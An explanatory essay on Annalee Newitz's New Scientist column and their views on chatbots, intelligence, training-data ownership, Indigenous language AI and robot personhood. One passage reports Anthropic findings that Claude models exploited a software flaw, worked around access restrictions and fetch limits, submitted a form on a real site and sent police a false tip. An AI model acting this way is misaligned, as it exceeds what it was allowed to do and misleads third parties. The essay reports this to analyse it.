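# Annalee Newitz's New Scientist column on AI, chatbots and technology

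## What is the column, and who writes it?

Annalee Newitz (born 1969) is an American science journalist and novelist who writes a monthly opinion column for *New Scientist*, a British popular science magazine. The column is broadly about technology and the future. At least three instalments since 2022 have been about artificial intelligence (AI), and others have been about online celebrity gossip and weather prediction. Newitz, who uses they/them pronouns, also writes fiction and nonfiction books and an occasional newsletter, *The Hypothesis*, where they announce new columns and publish short essays.

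Much of this writing concerns generative AI, software that produces text, images or other material after training on large collections of human work. A large language model is trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. A program compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, repeating this over an enormous quantity of writing. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers. The usual product is a chatbot, a program that answers people in ordinary conversation, and OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. "AI" is a broader term, and Newitz uses it broadly. In *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz*, a 2026 podcast from San Francisco's public broadcaster, KQED, they counted a smart grid (an electricity network that uses software to balance supply and demand) as AI and asked why investors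 were not putting their money there.

### How long it has run

The column was running by September 2019. The earliest firm evidence of it is Escape Pod's *Annalee Newitz*, an author biography on the science fiction podcast's site, which lists a monthly *New Scientist* column "about futurism", meaning attempts to work out what the future may hold. The biography was written between 2018 and September 2019, since it mentions the Lambda Literary Award that Newitz's first novel won in 2018 and gives September 2019 as the coming publication date of their second. The column could have started before the biography was written.

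Locus' *Annalee Newitz* (2023), a January 2023 profile in the science fiction trade magazine, describes Newitz as a current *New Scientist* columnist. In June 2025, Newitz told newsletter readers in The Hypothesis' *Robots are obsessed with 1990s web aesthetics* (2025) that the column was monthly and that the latest instalment was about the future of weather prediction.

In June 2026, Newitz announced a second magazine job, as editor-in-chief of *Starlog*, a science fiction magazine that had been dormant for 17 years. The job may still have left time for the column, since *Starlog* plans to publish only one oversized issue a year, according to Banks (2026) in *'Starlog' Magazine Returns as Once-a-Year Print Publication*. Banks adds that the first issue went on sale on 13 November. It is 100 pages long (Starlog, 2026). Newitz told KQED that the magazine would appear only in print and would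 contain no "AI slop", meaning low-quality machine-made content.

The column very likely still runs. The most recent dated evidence is from 25 September 2026, three months after the *Starlog* announcement, when an author biography still listed a monthly column in *New Scientist*. The biography accompanies *Six Books with Annalee Newitz* (2026), an interview on the fan-run review site nerds of a feather, flock together. Such biographies can be out of date, because authors and publicists reuse them. An undated biography, Convergence's *Annalee Newitz*, is better evidence in one respect. It describes Newitz's long-running podcast in the past tense but the column in the present, so whoever revised it had probably checked the list. The last instalment with a known subject is the one on weather, from around June 2025.

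### The career behind it

Newitz came to technology from the study of literature and popular culture. They finished a doctorate in English and American Studies at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1998, writing on monsters, psychopaths and capitalism in twentieth-century American popular culture. A book on the same theme, *Pretend We're Dead*, followed in 2006. A scholar of such material reads a horror film for what it can reveal about money and labour, whether or not the director had either in mind. Newitz still approaches popular culture this way, and the one column whose text they have reprinted at length begins with a television series and ends with a prediction about who will be rich.

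Newitz was already freelancing by the mid-1990s and became a full-time writer in 1999, when the weekly paper *Metro Silicon Valley* invited them to write a column. The column, *Techsploitation*, ran every week in various papers until 2008. For part of that time Newitz was also culture editor of the *San Francisco Bay Guardian*. In the KQED interview, they recalled that their first boss at the paper thought the internet was "in the air". Newitz replied that it is in a server. They told the story while explaining that AI, too, has a physical location, in data centres.

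After a science journalism fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Newitz spent a year as a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns and goes to court over civil liberties online. That job helps to explain why Newitz so often treats a technical question as one about rules and ownership. In November 2022, for example, with Twitter in turmoil, they argued in their newsletter that a public square should not be a for-profit enterprise. They wanted a social network funded by donors and governments, like public broadcasting, or one run by a nonprofit like Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia.

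In 2008 the publisher Gawker Media approached Newitz about a new blog, io9. Knight Science Journalism (2015), the MIT programme that had awarded the fellowship, says the blog was meant to cover futurism, pop culture, technology and where they meet, a description that would also fit the *New Scientist* column. Newitz ran io9 until it merged in 2015 with Gizmodo, Gawker's technology site. They edited the combined site for some months, then left for the technology news site Ars Technica, where they became technology culture editor.

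Newitz explains most clearly what they mean by writing about the future in a talk on "applied science fiction" from a June workshop at Arizona State University. They printed it in a newsletter issue called *i prefer not to admire problems*, which is undated, but the books it announces place it in 2023. Newitz places stories about the future on two scales. One runs from bleak to cheerful, and the other runs from writers who try to fix broken systems to writers who admire problems without suggesting any solution. Newitz calls public policy "a form of very near-future science fiction" because it also describes a world that does not exist yet. They say policy can allocate resources, but it takes a story to show how and why people might follow or break a regulation.

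That is a demanding standard, and a useful one to hold against Newitz's own columns.

### The columns

The fullest example of the column dates from November 2022. Newitz reprinted several paragraphs of it a week later in The Hypothesis' *The singularity is officially over* (2022). They had been watching *The Peripheral*, a series adapted from William Gibson's 2014 novel, when it struck them that cyberpunk had started to feel like the past. Gibson is one of the founders of cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about corporate dystopias, virtual reality and sentient machines.

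Newitz then writes that Silicon Valley invested in virtual reality and AI partly out of belief in the "singularity", a hypothetical event in which technology advances so fast that it transforms humanity. The novelist Vernor Vinge described it in the 1990s, and once told Newitz that living through it would be like seeing new mountains rise on the horizon.

*The Peripheral* has a different turning point, the "Jackpot", a series of man-made disasters that wreck the planet and shrink its population. The survivors include a rich class, the "klept", who have found a way to send data back to our present, where they set up companies to funnel money to various groups. A few want to change the future, but most are amusing themselves and treat the people of the past like pieces in a game. Newitz considers this the better guide to the future. They write that AI "will not usher in a new phase of existence"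 but will make "a small number of pseudo-monarchs very rich" while everyone else struggles over diminishing resources.

Newitz's argument depends on how well the fiction matches the inequality that readers already recognise, because a television drama is not evidence about who profits from AI and the reprinted paragraphs offer none. The conclusion also links two separate claims, but AI could make a few people enormously rich and still transform human life. The passage ends with a warning and no remedy, so on Newitz's own scale it is closer to admiring the problem than they would presumably like. The proposal for a public social network appears in the surrounding newsletter issue, not in the excerpt. The column came out a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the AI that Newitz was writing about was mainly the self-aware computer of science fiction and of Silicon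 Valley's hopes.

The newsletter also includes a correction to the column, which had said that cyberpunk imagined virtual worlds based on "20th-century technocracy", or rule by technical experts. The novelist Ken MacLeod objected on Twitter that technocrats were closer to the heroes of science fiction's earlier Golden Age, military-industrial men whose goals were the opposite of those of cyberpunk's chaotic antiheroes. Newitz agreed and suggested "techno-oligarchy" or "anarcho-capitalism" instead. Both terms emphasize private wealth, which Newitz was plainly attacking in the column.

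Other columns were closer to reporting. In 2023 Newitz interviewed a member of the negotiating team of the Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, about why AI concerned the union so much. The Guild was on strike for much of that year, and its demands included limits on studios' use of AI. Two more columns appear in an undated newsletter issue called *commodify your intelligence*, which is probably from late 2023 because it mentions the war in Gaza. One was about Indigenous researchers who use AI to teach their languages to a new generation, and the other was about online celebrity gossip as a distraction from news of the war.

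The language column is in the same newsletter issue as an essay attacking the AI industry for commodification, which here means turning human thought into something that can be priced, owned and sold. A few paragraphs after that opening essay, Newitz mentions, without apparent disapproval, people who had found a use for AI, which someone who read only the essay might not expect.

The remaining topic is weather prediction, which Newitz covered in 2025. AI has made a real difference in forecasting, so the column may well have discussed AI, but Newitz mentions the subject in only half a sentence of the newsletter and doesn't describe the argument.

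### The evidence for Newitz's views

The subjects of five columns are known. If the column has appeared every month since September 2019, it had reached about 85 instalments by September 2026, so five is a small sample, and Newitz picked it. One of the five is available as a long excerpt, with cuts made by Newitz, and the other four only as summaries of a sentence or less. This is enough to show what sort of subject Newitz takes on and, in one case, how they argue, but not how often they write about AI or whether their view of it changed from year to year.

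Ordinary readers have also had difficulty getting access to the magazine. In 2023 Newitz reported with some delight that *New Scientist* had agreed to take their columns from behind its paywall. By the time of the Indigenous languages column, readers needed a free account to read one.

The newsletter fills some of the gap. Newitz describes it as "a mix of science news, historical analysis, and evidence-based speculation" and promises no regular schedule. Number 25 went out in November 2022 and number 38 in June 2025, which makes thirteen issues in about thirty months. The column appears twelve times a year, so most columns from that period cannot have had an issue of their own. But the newsletter does contain whole arguments in Newitz's own words on matters the column also covers. The June 2025 issue, for instance, is largely about their novella *Automatic Noodle*, whose robots want to run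 a restaurant, and about personhood, the status of a being whose interests and rights others must respect.

Newitz's newsletter, *The Hypothesis*, is less restrained than the magazine column, however. Newitz swears, settles scores and promotes books in it, and may try out ideas that a magazine editor would have questioned. The newsletter and the column share an outlook, as far as they can be compared, but a view in the newsletter is evidence of what Newitz thinks and only indirect evidence of what *New Scientist* has printed.

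Interviews need a little more caution. The KQED conversation is the most recent long statement of Newitz's opinions on large language models, and it includes topics that none of the five known columns cover, such as what archaeology has taught Newitz about written language. But it is also informal talk among friends, with jokes and exaggerations. KQED warns that the transcript is computer-generated and may contain errors, and it gets Newitz's own name wrong at one point.

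## What does Newitz think chatbots and generative AI can and cannot do?

Newitz accepts that chatbots are useful for some work, including programming, but thinks they reproduce only the part of a mind that an employer can buy. Newitz gives the fullest written account of this view in the short essay that opens *commodify your intelligence*, and the fullest spoken account in a 2026 interview with KQED.

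The essay is probably from November 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old, because Newitz mentions in the same newsletter issue that they had recently reviewed two books. The first review ran in the *Washington Post* on 17 October 2023, judging by the link Coopersmith (2023) sent to a mailing list in *review of How Infrastructure Works*. The second ran in the *New York Times Book Review* on 5 November, according to Author Wars' catalogue entry *Novels & Stories*.

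### From IQ tests to chatbots

Newitz starts with the word "intelligence", arguing that anyone who sets out to build it assumes people can measure it objectively. Because Silicon Valley pays for the work, investors then put a price on intelligence. Newitz compares AI to a mind cut up like meat and sold as commodities.

Newitz argues that this has been going on for more than a century. IQ tests, which turn a person's answers to a set of problems into one number, became popular in the 1910s. Institutions used them to decide who could have jobs, school places and even certain civil rights. In 1923 the Hungarian Marxist philosopher György Lukács described how workers' abilities stop being part of their personality and become things to "own" or "dispose of". He was writing about capitalism's effect on everyone, but thought journalism was an especially grotesque case because journalists sell their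 knowledge, temperament and powers of expression. Newitz, a journalist, takes from Lukács the idea that knowledge workers have to think thoughts that are not their own.

Newitz calls ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney "perfect expressions" of this treatment of the mind. They came from the thoughts of workers who do not own the result and get no credit for it. Newitz concludes that if such a program models human intelligence at all, it models "a fully exploited knowledge worker" and leaves out the "messy complexity" of an actual human.

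The essay is only a few paragraphs long and does not separate its three claims, which are about measurement, ownership and how much a model resembles a person. Evidence for one may not support the others.

### Can anyone measure intelligence?

Newitz repeated the claim about measurement in an August 2025 interview, *In “Automatic Noodle,” The Robots Run The Restaurant* (Lamar, 2025). They complained that "AI zealots" treat intelligence as something to quantify, buy and sell when nobody knows what it is, and called this thinking "very eugenics-oriented". Eugenics was the movement to breed supposedly superior people, and its supporters made heavy use of early IQ tests. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) similarly places AI in a long series of systems that automate, quantify and structure social activity.

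Researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence, but developers can build a chatbot without one because training a model to predict text doesn't require scoring its intelligence. Measurement becomes important when companies want to compare and sell models, and even then they mostly measure performance on particular tasks.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $40 per million it returns. This is close to Newitz's picture of thought sold by the cut, but Anthropic charges by the number of tokens, regardless of the quality of the answer.

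*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a more serious attempt to measure something with economic value. It consists of 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, in fields including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a human professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers give the written brief and accompanying files to an AI agent, a model that can carry out a task in many steps using software. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good, meaning that a reasonable client would accept it.

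The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The claim that generative AI is incapable of professional work is now out of date, but Newitz did not make that claim in the essay, so the result does not refute them.

The researchers first tried scoring the work with detailed checklists, but found that a piece of design could satisfy the list and still fall below professional standards. They went back to asking people for an overall judgement, and the evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. So it is possible to measure fairly reliably whether a piece of work is good enough to sell. Mazeika and colleagues do not say that the score also measures intelligence. They left out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people, so even a perfect score would not mean that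 AI could replace every freelancer.

### Who owns the work that AI learned from?

A model's score on the index doesn't depend on whether its makers paid for their training material or stole it. But the index does contain a small example of what Lukács was describing, because the freelancers' skill had become a set of objects they could sell a second time, cheaply. The researchers bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each, while the projects in the finished index had originally cost an average of $633. Unlike many authors whose books AI companies used for training, the freelancers agreed to the sale, and the researchers wanted the samples for testing AI rather than training it.

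In the United States, their legal case usually depends on fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider factors including the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market for the original. "Where US Courts Stand on AI Training" (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, although one of them said that such copying will often be illegal. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not settle whether training generative AI is fair use. Authors and news publishers were still suing OpenAI and Microsoft in November, according to "The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright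 Infringement Litigation" (Authors Alliance, November 2026).

Some authors have received compensation. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement got final approval in July 2026. Those claims were about how the company obtained its copies, and the settlement does not decide whether companies may train on books they have bought.

Newitz's complaint is moral, and a court could reject it on legal grounds without deciding whether it is morally right. A finding of fair use means that a company may use an author's work without asking or paying, which is what Newitz objects to. A finding against fair use may not help workers either. The winner in the ROSS case was Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and was protecting summaries that its employees write but do not own.

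Newitz goes too far in treating the training material as the work of employees. Many novelists keep their copyright, and people wrote much of the internet unpaid, because they wanted to. Lukács's workers were under pressure to sell their abilities but received a wage, whereas someone whose blog ended up in a training set sold nothing. The blogger's grievance is different from the one in the essay, and may be worse.

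Better models could help the authors argue that AI competes with the people whose work went into it. That argument is easier to make if a program can do two-fifths of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard.

### Does a model resemble a person?

In the sentence about the exploited knowledge worker, which begins with "if", Newitz takes the industry's description of its product at face value and imagines a human who fits it. That person would accept almost any assignment, never ask for credit and own nothing they make. This is accurate satire of the chatbot as a product.

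It is less convincing as an account of what a model has learned. Training data includes jokes, quarrels, fan fiction and confessions as well as office work, and a language model can imitate all of them. Chatbots act like obliging employees largely because of later training, when developers reward helpful answers. If developers made other choices at that stage, the program would look much less like a knowledge worker, but it would be no closer to being a whole person.

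The Remote Labor Index cannot settle whether an AI system is a person. The system receives a brief and some files, and evaluators judge only the files it produces. This tests only the part of a worker that Newitz says capitalism buys. A system could get a perfect score without having any experiences or interests, and a human who failed every project would still be a person.

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow thinks it is unproductive to ask whether AI can do someone's job. Doctorow (2026) argues in *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* that what a machine does matters much less than whom it does it for and whom it does it to. This view explains Newitz's likes and dislikes rather better than Newitz's own remarks about measurement do, and it helps explain why they could take an interest in using AI to save languages.

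### AI that teaches languages

Newitz summarizes the *New Scientist* column on Indigenous languages in half a sentence, without naming a researcher or project, but plenty of work of this kind is under way.

Most chatbots learn from about 100 of the world's 7,000 languages, according to a World Economic Forum figure cited in Zoomer's *How AI Could Help Safeguard Indigenous Languages* (2025). Michael Running Wolf, a Northern Cheyenne computer engineer who used to work on Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, leads the First Languages AI Reality initiative at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. Its researchers are building speech recognition for more than 200 endangered North American languages, according to NBCU Academy's *How Indigenous Engineers Are Using AI to Preserve Their Culture*.

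Speech recognition turns sound into text. People who know the language first transcribe a set of recordings. A model then learns which patterns of sound go with which written words, until it can transcribe new speech. This lets a device recognise what a learner has just said and respond to it, so learners can practise speaking when no fluent speaker is around. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?*, Running Wolf's group has built a portable "language in a box", a spoken course that the group can program for different languages.

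The same technology helps linguists transcribe old recordings. Sally Nicholas, a linguist working on Cook Islands Māori, had so many hours of tape that she joked she would die before she finished transcribing them. Dartmouth's *Language Preservation Efforts Get an AI Boost* describes how she worked with Dartmouth linguist Rolando Coto Solano and others on a speech recognition system that speeds up transcription. This makes more stories available for use in lessons.

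Communities have good reasons for wanting to control this material. In 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes recorded Passamaquoddy songs and stories on wax cylinders, some of them sacred and not for outsiders. The tribes had no access to the recordings for nearly a century. In late 2024 the Standing Rock Sioux were in court with an educational materials company, which they accused of keeping and profiting from recordings of their elders and asking the tribe to pay for access. Smithsonian magazine reports both cases. Running Wolf told NBCU Academy that the data comes from speakers "who may have passed away", and that the community must always keep its relationship to the data. Such speakers cannot give permission for a new use. Some material also has rules about when it can be shared. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist whose tribal language is Owens Valley Paiute, points out that his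 tribe tells certain stories only in winter, a custom that is hard to keep on the internet.

Communities and participants can control their data in several ways. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, describes a Māori project that keeps its computer on a rack in Kaitaia, a poor rural town in New Zealand, and keeps control of the community's data. Danielle Boyer, an Anishinaabe roboticist, and Jacqueline Brixey, who built a chatbot that speaks Choctaw, let participants withdraw their recordings at any time. How much withdrawal achieves depends on the technology. Boyer's robot, a toy that sits on a child's shoulder, recognises a question and then plays a recording of a real child's voice, and anyone can delete a recording. If a model has already trained on a recording, deleting the file does not remove what the model learned, and the developers may have to retrain the model.

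General chatbots have often handled these languages badly. Brixey told Smithsonian magazine that ChatGPT wrote ungrammatical Choctaw and made up tribal stories. The magazine also describes AI-generated books for learning Abenaki, sold on Amazon, with wrong translations and words that aren't Abenaki. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a language with few speakers has few people who can catch them. The Dial's *AI Won’t Protect Endangered Languages* (2024) makes a deeper objection in its subtitle, that characters on a screen "mean nothing without agency and intention". This is a fair objection to a chatbot that invents Choctaw sentences, but a weaker one to Boyer's robot, which repeats what a child meant to say. Boyer also insists that people must learn languages from people.

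These projects are a problem for the essay's first sentence, because people can build a speech recogniser for Cook Islands Māori without believing that intelligence is measurable. The projects differ from the industry Newitz attacks mainly in who owns them, and even that difference is incomplete, because tools that can help to save a language may rely on commercial models that learned from other people's writing. Coleman's translation tool gives the rules of Paiute to an ordinary large language model. Researchers at Dartmouth used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to translate into Nüshu, a script that women in southern China once used to write to each other in secret, after showing it only 35 pairs of sentences.

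### Is language such a big deal?

In the KQED interview, Newitz asks how much language matters. They say writers like to think that it makes humans special, but large language models handle it well. Newitz suggests that perhaps "language is no big deal" and something else makes humans interesting, and half-seriously proposes cooking.

Newitz supports this with archaeology. They say that ancient civilisations that left writing are often harder to understand than those that did not, because the writing bewitches the people who study it. A king could pay to have things written down, so modern readers imagine that everyone thought about the king constantly. In Rome, powerful men left nasty remarks about freed slaves and sex workers, whose own opinions are missing.

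This is a good argument against trusting texts too much, but it is about writing, and Newitz had started with language. The freed slaves and sex workers of Rome presumably talked as much as anyone. Newitz also says the models do all this "so easily", which is odd, because a child learns to talk from far less text and for less money. A few minutes earlier, Newitz had estimated that AI in San Francisco alone had absorbed $200 billion of investment in six years.

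Alexis Madrigal, one of the hosts, has a narrower version that is easier to defend. Madrigal used to think that only something conscious could use language this well, but now believes the models do so without consciousness. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so Madrigal is assuming they lack it. But if fluent conversation is possible without a mind, fluency is poor evidence of personhood. That would fit with Newitz being "not convinced" that today's models are people.

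Newitz is more certain that chatbots have bodies, even though they seem to speak out of thin air. Newitz says those bodies are data centres, usually in poorer places and out of the user's sight, and calls the arrangement colonial. Robin Sloan, the other host, objected that a model's real landscape is language. Newitz answered that it is circuitry, wires and electrical current, and Sloan conceded with a joke.

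Sloan had a point, though. The comparison is a good reminder that AI uses land and electricity, but a data centre is not much like an animal's body. One building can run many different models, and copies of one model can run in many buildings at once, so it would be hard to say which model's body had died if one building were switched off.

Newitz thinks AI can be useful. They have heard many accounts of Anthropic's products helping with software development, and they compare the technology to a calculator in the nineteenth century, a tool that gets people to a certain point so that they can build on it. They want some investment in AI to continue, with part of the money going to universities that study its effects on people. They complain that companies have stuffed it into products where nobody wants it and it gets in the way of work.

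Newitz is less impressed that developers cannot fully explain how the models work, because no single person understands Microsoft Windows either. This comparison overlooks that engineers wrote Windows and someone could explain most of its parts, whereas nobody wrote the billions of numbers that training produced inside a language model.

Newitz objects to using a machine to determine what a society's members want. Newitz calls the models "sentence completion" and borrows the linguist Emily Bender's phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Newitz thinks asking such a system what humans are is a way of avoiding a vote. This worry would be reasonable even if the system understood everything perfectly, because an accurate guess about how people would vote does not give them a say.

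### Does the interview fit the essay?

The essay and the interview seem hard to reconcile at first. In the essay, Newitz says AI companies have taken something precious from writers, but in the interview Newitz suggests that writing may not have been "that cool of an invention in the first place". The essay also treats human workers as the wronged party, whereas Newitz told KQED that most language model companies plan "to build people and then buy and sell them", which would make the machine the victim if it ever turned out to be a person.

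The disagreement about writing is smaller than it looks. Writers can deserve payment for a skill that a machine can copy, even if writing is not the essence of humanity, just as a carpenter loses something valuable when someone steals their tools. In the 2023 essay, Newitz asserted without explanation that a model trained on human work would leave out most of what makes a human. The interview offers a possible reason. If language is only one ability among many, and can exist apart from the rest, then a machine that has mastered it could be extremely capable and still be what the essay calls a single cut of meat, lacking most human abilities.

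Newitz's comparison of chatbots to calculators is harder to reconcile with the argument against selling people. Newitz thinks that current models are tools and that the companies are trying to build something more. These views are consistent as far as they go, but they mean that the argument against selling people applies to what the companies hope to make, while the argument about unpaid writers applies to what they sell now.

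## How does Newitz use history to judge robots and new technology?

Newitz uses a comparison with history to argue against building people in order to sell them. They made this argument in an essay in The Hypothesis on 4 June 2025, two months before their novella *Automatic Noodle* came out.

### The usual questions about robots

Newitz reduces a decade of business plans and journalism about AI to five questions. Will robots take our jobs? Will they rise up and destroy us? How can we make them obey? When will they solve all our problems? When will they do the jobs nobody wants? Newitz thinks white people asked almost the same questions about Black people under Jim Crow, the laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South until the 1960s. Men asked them about women during the campaign for the vote, and the US government is asking them about immigrants now.

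The list oddly mixes fears and hopes, and Newitz attributes both to an "ownership class". Owners want workers who can do everything for them, but they also find workers with that ability frightening.

Newitz would rather ask where robots will want to live and work, how they will cope with traumatic memories, what they will find beautiful, and how they will conduct their romances. Newitz also wants to know how robots will protect themselves from humans who are still asking the first set of questions.

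Newitz tries out some answers in *Automatic Noodle*, which is set in San Francisco in the 2060s, after a civil war in which California broke away from the United States. Tens of thousands of robots fought for the new country, and the survivors have a few civil rights as a result. They can work and move about freely, but they cannot vote, open a bank account or own a business. Four of them want to run a noodle restaurant anyway, and they advertise it with a 1990s-style website. Newitz imagines the robots enjoying that style with some bitterness, as queer audiences enjoy old films with exaggeratedly gay villains. The robots' war service pointedly recalls that of Black Americans, who fought in two world wars and came home to segregation.

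### Is the comparison fair?

According to Newitz, many developers say they are about to create a new form of personhood. Newitz argues that if the developers are right, it is wrong to begin by planning how to own and control the new people. Few readers would dispute that, but it is harder to say what it means for the machines that companies actually build.

The comparison works best for the question about jobs. A politician who says that immigrants take jobs leaves out the employer who hired them, and the question "Will robots take our jobs?" also leaves out the employer. But workers ask this question as well as owners. The Writers Guild asked it during the 2023 strike, although the union's version included the employer.

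The comparison with history works less well for the question about obedience. Black Americans and women were always people, and the men who denied them rights could have seen that. Nobody knows whether a chatbot is a person, and Newitz is not convinced that today's models are, so a company that treats its chatbot as a tool may be right.

Designed minds would also differ from oppressed people in a way that has no historical precedent. Slaveholders falsely claimed that the people they enslaved were content, but a developer might be able to make that claim true of a machine by training it to want only to be useful. Newitz could reply that controlling someone for profit by choosing their desires is worse than locking them up. They come close to this argument when they write that companies expect to make money from artificial people "if we imprison or abuse them correctly with software".

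Giving robots the vote raises a more practical problem, one that no suffrage campaign ever had to deal with. A company could copy a robot's software ten thousand times overnight and might win an election if every copy had a vote.

People also have reasons to control a machine that has no wish to rebel. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took during testing and internal work. They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through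 a site about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026).

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. They are still useful for testing Newitz's argument, because none of them required resentment or a desire for freedom. A model trying to finish a task can cause trouble simply by bypassing obstacles. Anthropic says that even in more serious incidents, which occurred during cybersecurity exercises, the models kept to the tasks testers had set them. The Philadelphia police do not own AI, but they have a good reason to ask how to make it obey.

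Newitz writes that AI people, "if they emerged" now, would be oppressed. The accusation therefore concerns beings that may not exist yet, and it is no reason to leave a program unrestricted if the program is not a person. Societies also restrict free people. A surgeon needs a licence, and a human who broke into a government server would be in far more trouble than Claude.

But Newitz offers no way to tell when the "if" has come true. Cutting off a tool's internet access, retraining it or deleting it is ordinary maintenance, but doing the equivalent to a person could mean detention, brainwashing or killing. A developer who is unsure which of these is happening needs both lists of questions, including the first, which Newitz wants to discard.

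### Asimov's laws

The best-known answer to the question about obedience comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Under his three laws of robotics, a robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey humans unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the other two. The laws still have admirers, and Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) suggests only that they may need some updating.

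Newitz called Asimov's laws of robotics a recipe for enslavement on a podcast in February 2024. They complained that the laws had become almost a dogma among AI researchers as well as science fiction writers, and that the laws make it look easy to turn ethics into code.

The complaint about slavery follows from the order of the laws. Asimov's robots are intelligent enough to weigh human safety against orders and their own survival, yet they must put their survival last, below even a trivial order from a stranger. That ranking is monstrous if the robot is a person rather than a tool like a lawnmower.

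In Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround", which Nautilus retells, two men on Mercury whose life support is failing send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium. Speedy ends up stumbling in circles around the selenium pool. The men had given the order casually, so the second law, which makes robots obey orders, had only a weak effect. The manufacturer had strengthened the third law, which makes robots protect themselves, because Speedy was expensive. Danger near the pool triggered that law. At a certain distance the two laws balanced, and Speedy could neither go on nor come back, even though each law was working as its designers intended.

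Newitz said on the podcast that every story in *I, Robot*, the collection that includes "Runaround", is about a disaster caused by believing in the laws. This is a slight exaggeration, since in one story a robot nursemaid saves a child's life and nothing much goes wrong. But most of the stories are puzzles about laws that don't work as intended, so a reader who takes the stories as a design manual has misunderstood them.

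For a more realistic picture, Newitz turned to *RoboCop*, the 1987 film about a cyborg police officer who has public-spirited instructions and a secret one that protects the executives of the company that made him. Newitz thinks real laws of robotics would turn out this way. This criticism is stronger than the one about slavery because it holds whether or not the machine is a person.

The same conversation covered ASIMOV, a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to measure the ethical difficulty of different uses of autonomous systems. Newitz compared it to the security ratings companies use to reassure the public. Newitz thought the military mainly wanted accurate targeting and fewer civilian deaths, and should say so instead of talking about ethics.

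Newitz gave some credit to an international declaration on military AI because it called for trained operators and for systems that people can understand. Newitz wanted the same for self-driving cars. This request for more human control over machines suggests that Newitz objects in the 2025 essay to owning persons, not to supervising tools.

### Uprisings and pottery

Asimov was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers. In the newsletter's description, Newitz writes that humans invented such uprisings to reassure themselves that they are a "worthy adversary" for their machines, "rather than merely their boring aunties".

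The joke about aunties is good and partly true, since an enemy at least pays attention, but it does not fit the play that introduced the word "robot", which comes from the Czech for forced labour. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, a company mass-produces artificial workers, who revolt and kill almost everyone. Audiences four years after the Russian Revolution had less flattering reasons to worry about workers. Newitz's remarks about the ownership class explain the play much better.

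In the same description, Newitz says that fired pottery changed the world more than the internet will. They give no argument there, but an obvious one is that pots let people boil food and protect stores from damp and mice, which affected daily life for nearly everyone, including the many people who left no writing. Ranking inventions by their effect on daily life gives different results from ranking them by share prices. Newitz likes history that looks beyond the elite. In November 2020 they recommended in The Hypothesis a television drama about London brothels because it found social power outside mansions and palaces.

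Nobody can check the claim yet. Pottery has had roughly 20,000 years to show its effects, and the public internet has had about forty.

### Lost cities and lost websites

None of the *New Scientist* columns with a known subject is about archaeology. Newitz compares an ancient society with a modern technology most fully in *The internet as we know it is doomed* (2021), an issue of the newsletter The Hypothesis from around the time their book *Four Lost Cities* came out.

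About 9,000 years ago, the Levant had a handful of settlements with thousands of residents, at a time when most people lived in nomadic groups of fewer than 100. Some lasted 2,000 years. About 7,500 years ago, people left them for small villages, and large cities did not return to the region for another 2,000 years.

As Basta, in what is now Jordan, grew, residents added second floors and then divided their rooms into smaller and smaller spaces. The anthropologist Ian Kuijt sees this as evidence of crowding and lost privacy. He believes that crowding and the rise of powerful families made it hard for the whole community to take part in rituals. Newitz adds that people then lost faith in their leaders and in each other, and saw no reason to stay. Newitz rules out climate as the reason people left, because residents had coped with earlier shifts by changing their diet, and doubts that disease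 was to blame, because many modern cities have survived epidemics.

Newitz then compares the internet to Basta. Early bulletin boards and chat rooms were like the villages, Facebook and YouTube are like the crowded settlements, and encrypted services such as WhatsApp are like the extra walls. Users no longer trust the people in charge, and few online events feel open to everyone. Newitz will not be surprised if the internet is dead in less than a century. It may return hundreds or thousands of years later in a form that nobody can guess, as cities returned in Mesopotamia with kings, taxes and slaves.

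The comparison is shrewd about social media but unconvincing about the internet as a whole. People who gave up on Basta left town, but someone who leaves Facebook for Discord or TikTok is still online, which is more like moving to a different house in Basta. The account of Basta is also uncertain. Kuijt was offering a hypothesis, and modern cities have sewers and medicine that Basta lacked, so their survival is weak evidence of what an epidemic could do there. If disease did empty the settlements, the comparison with Facebook fails.

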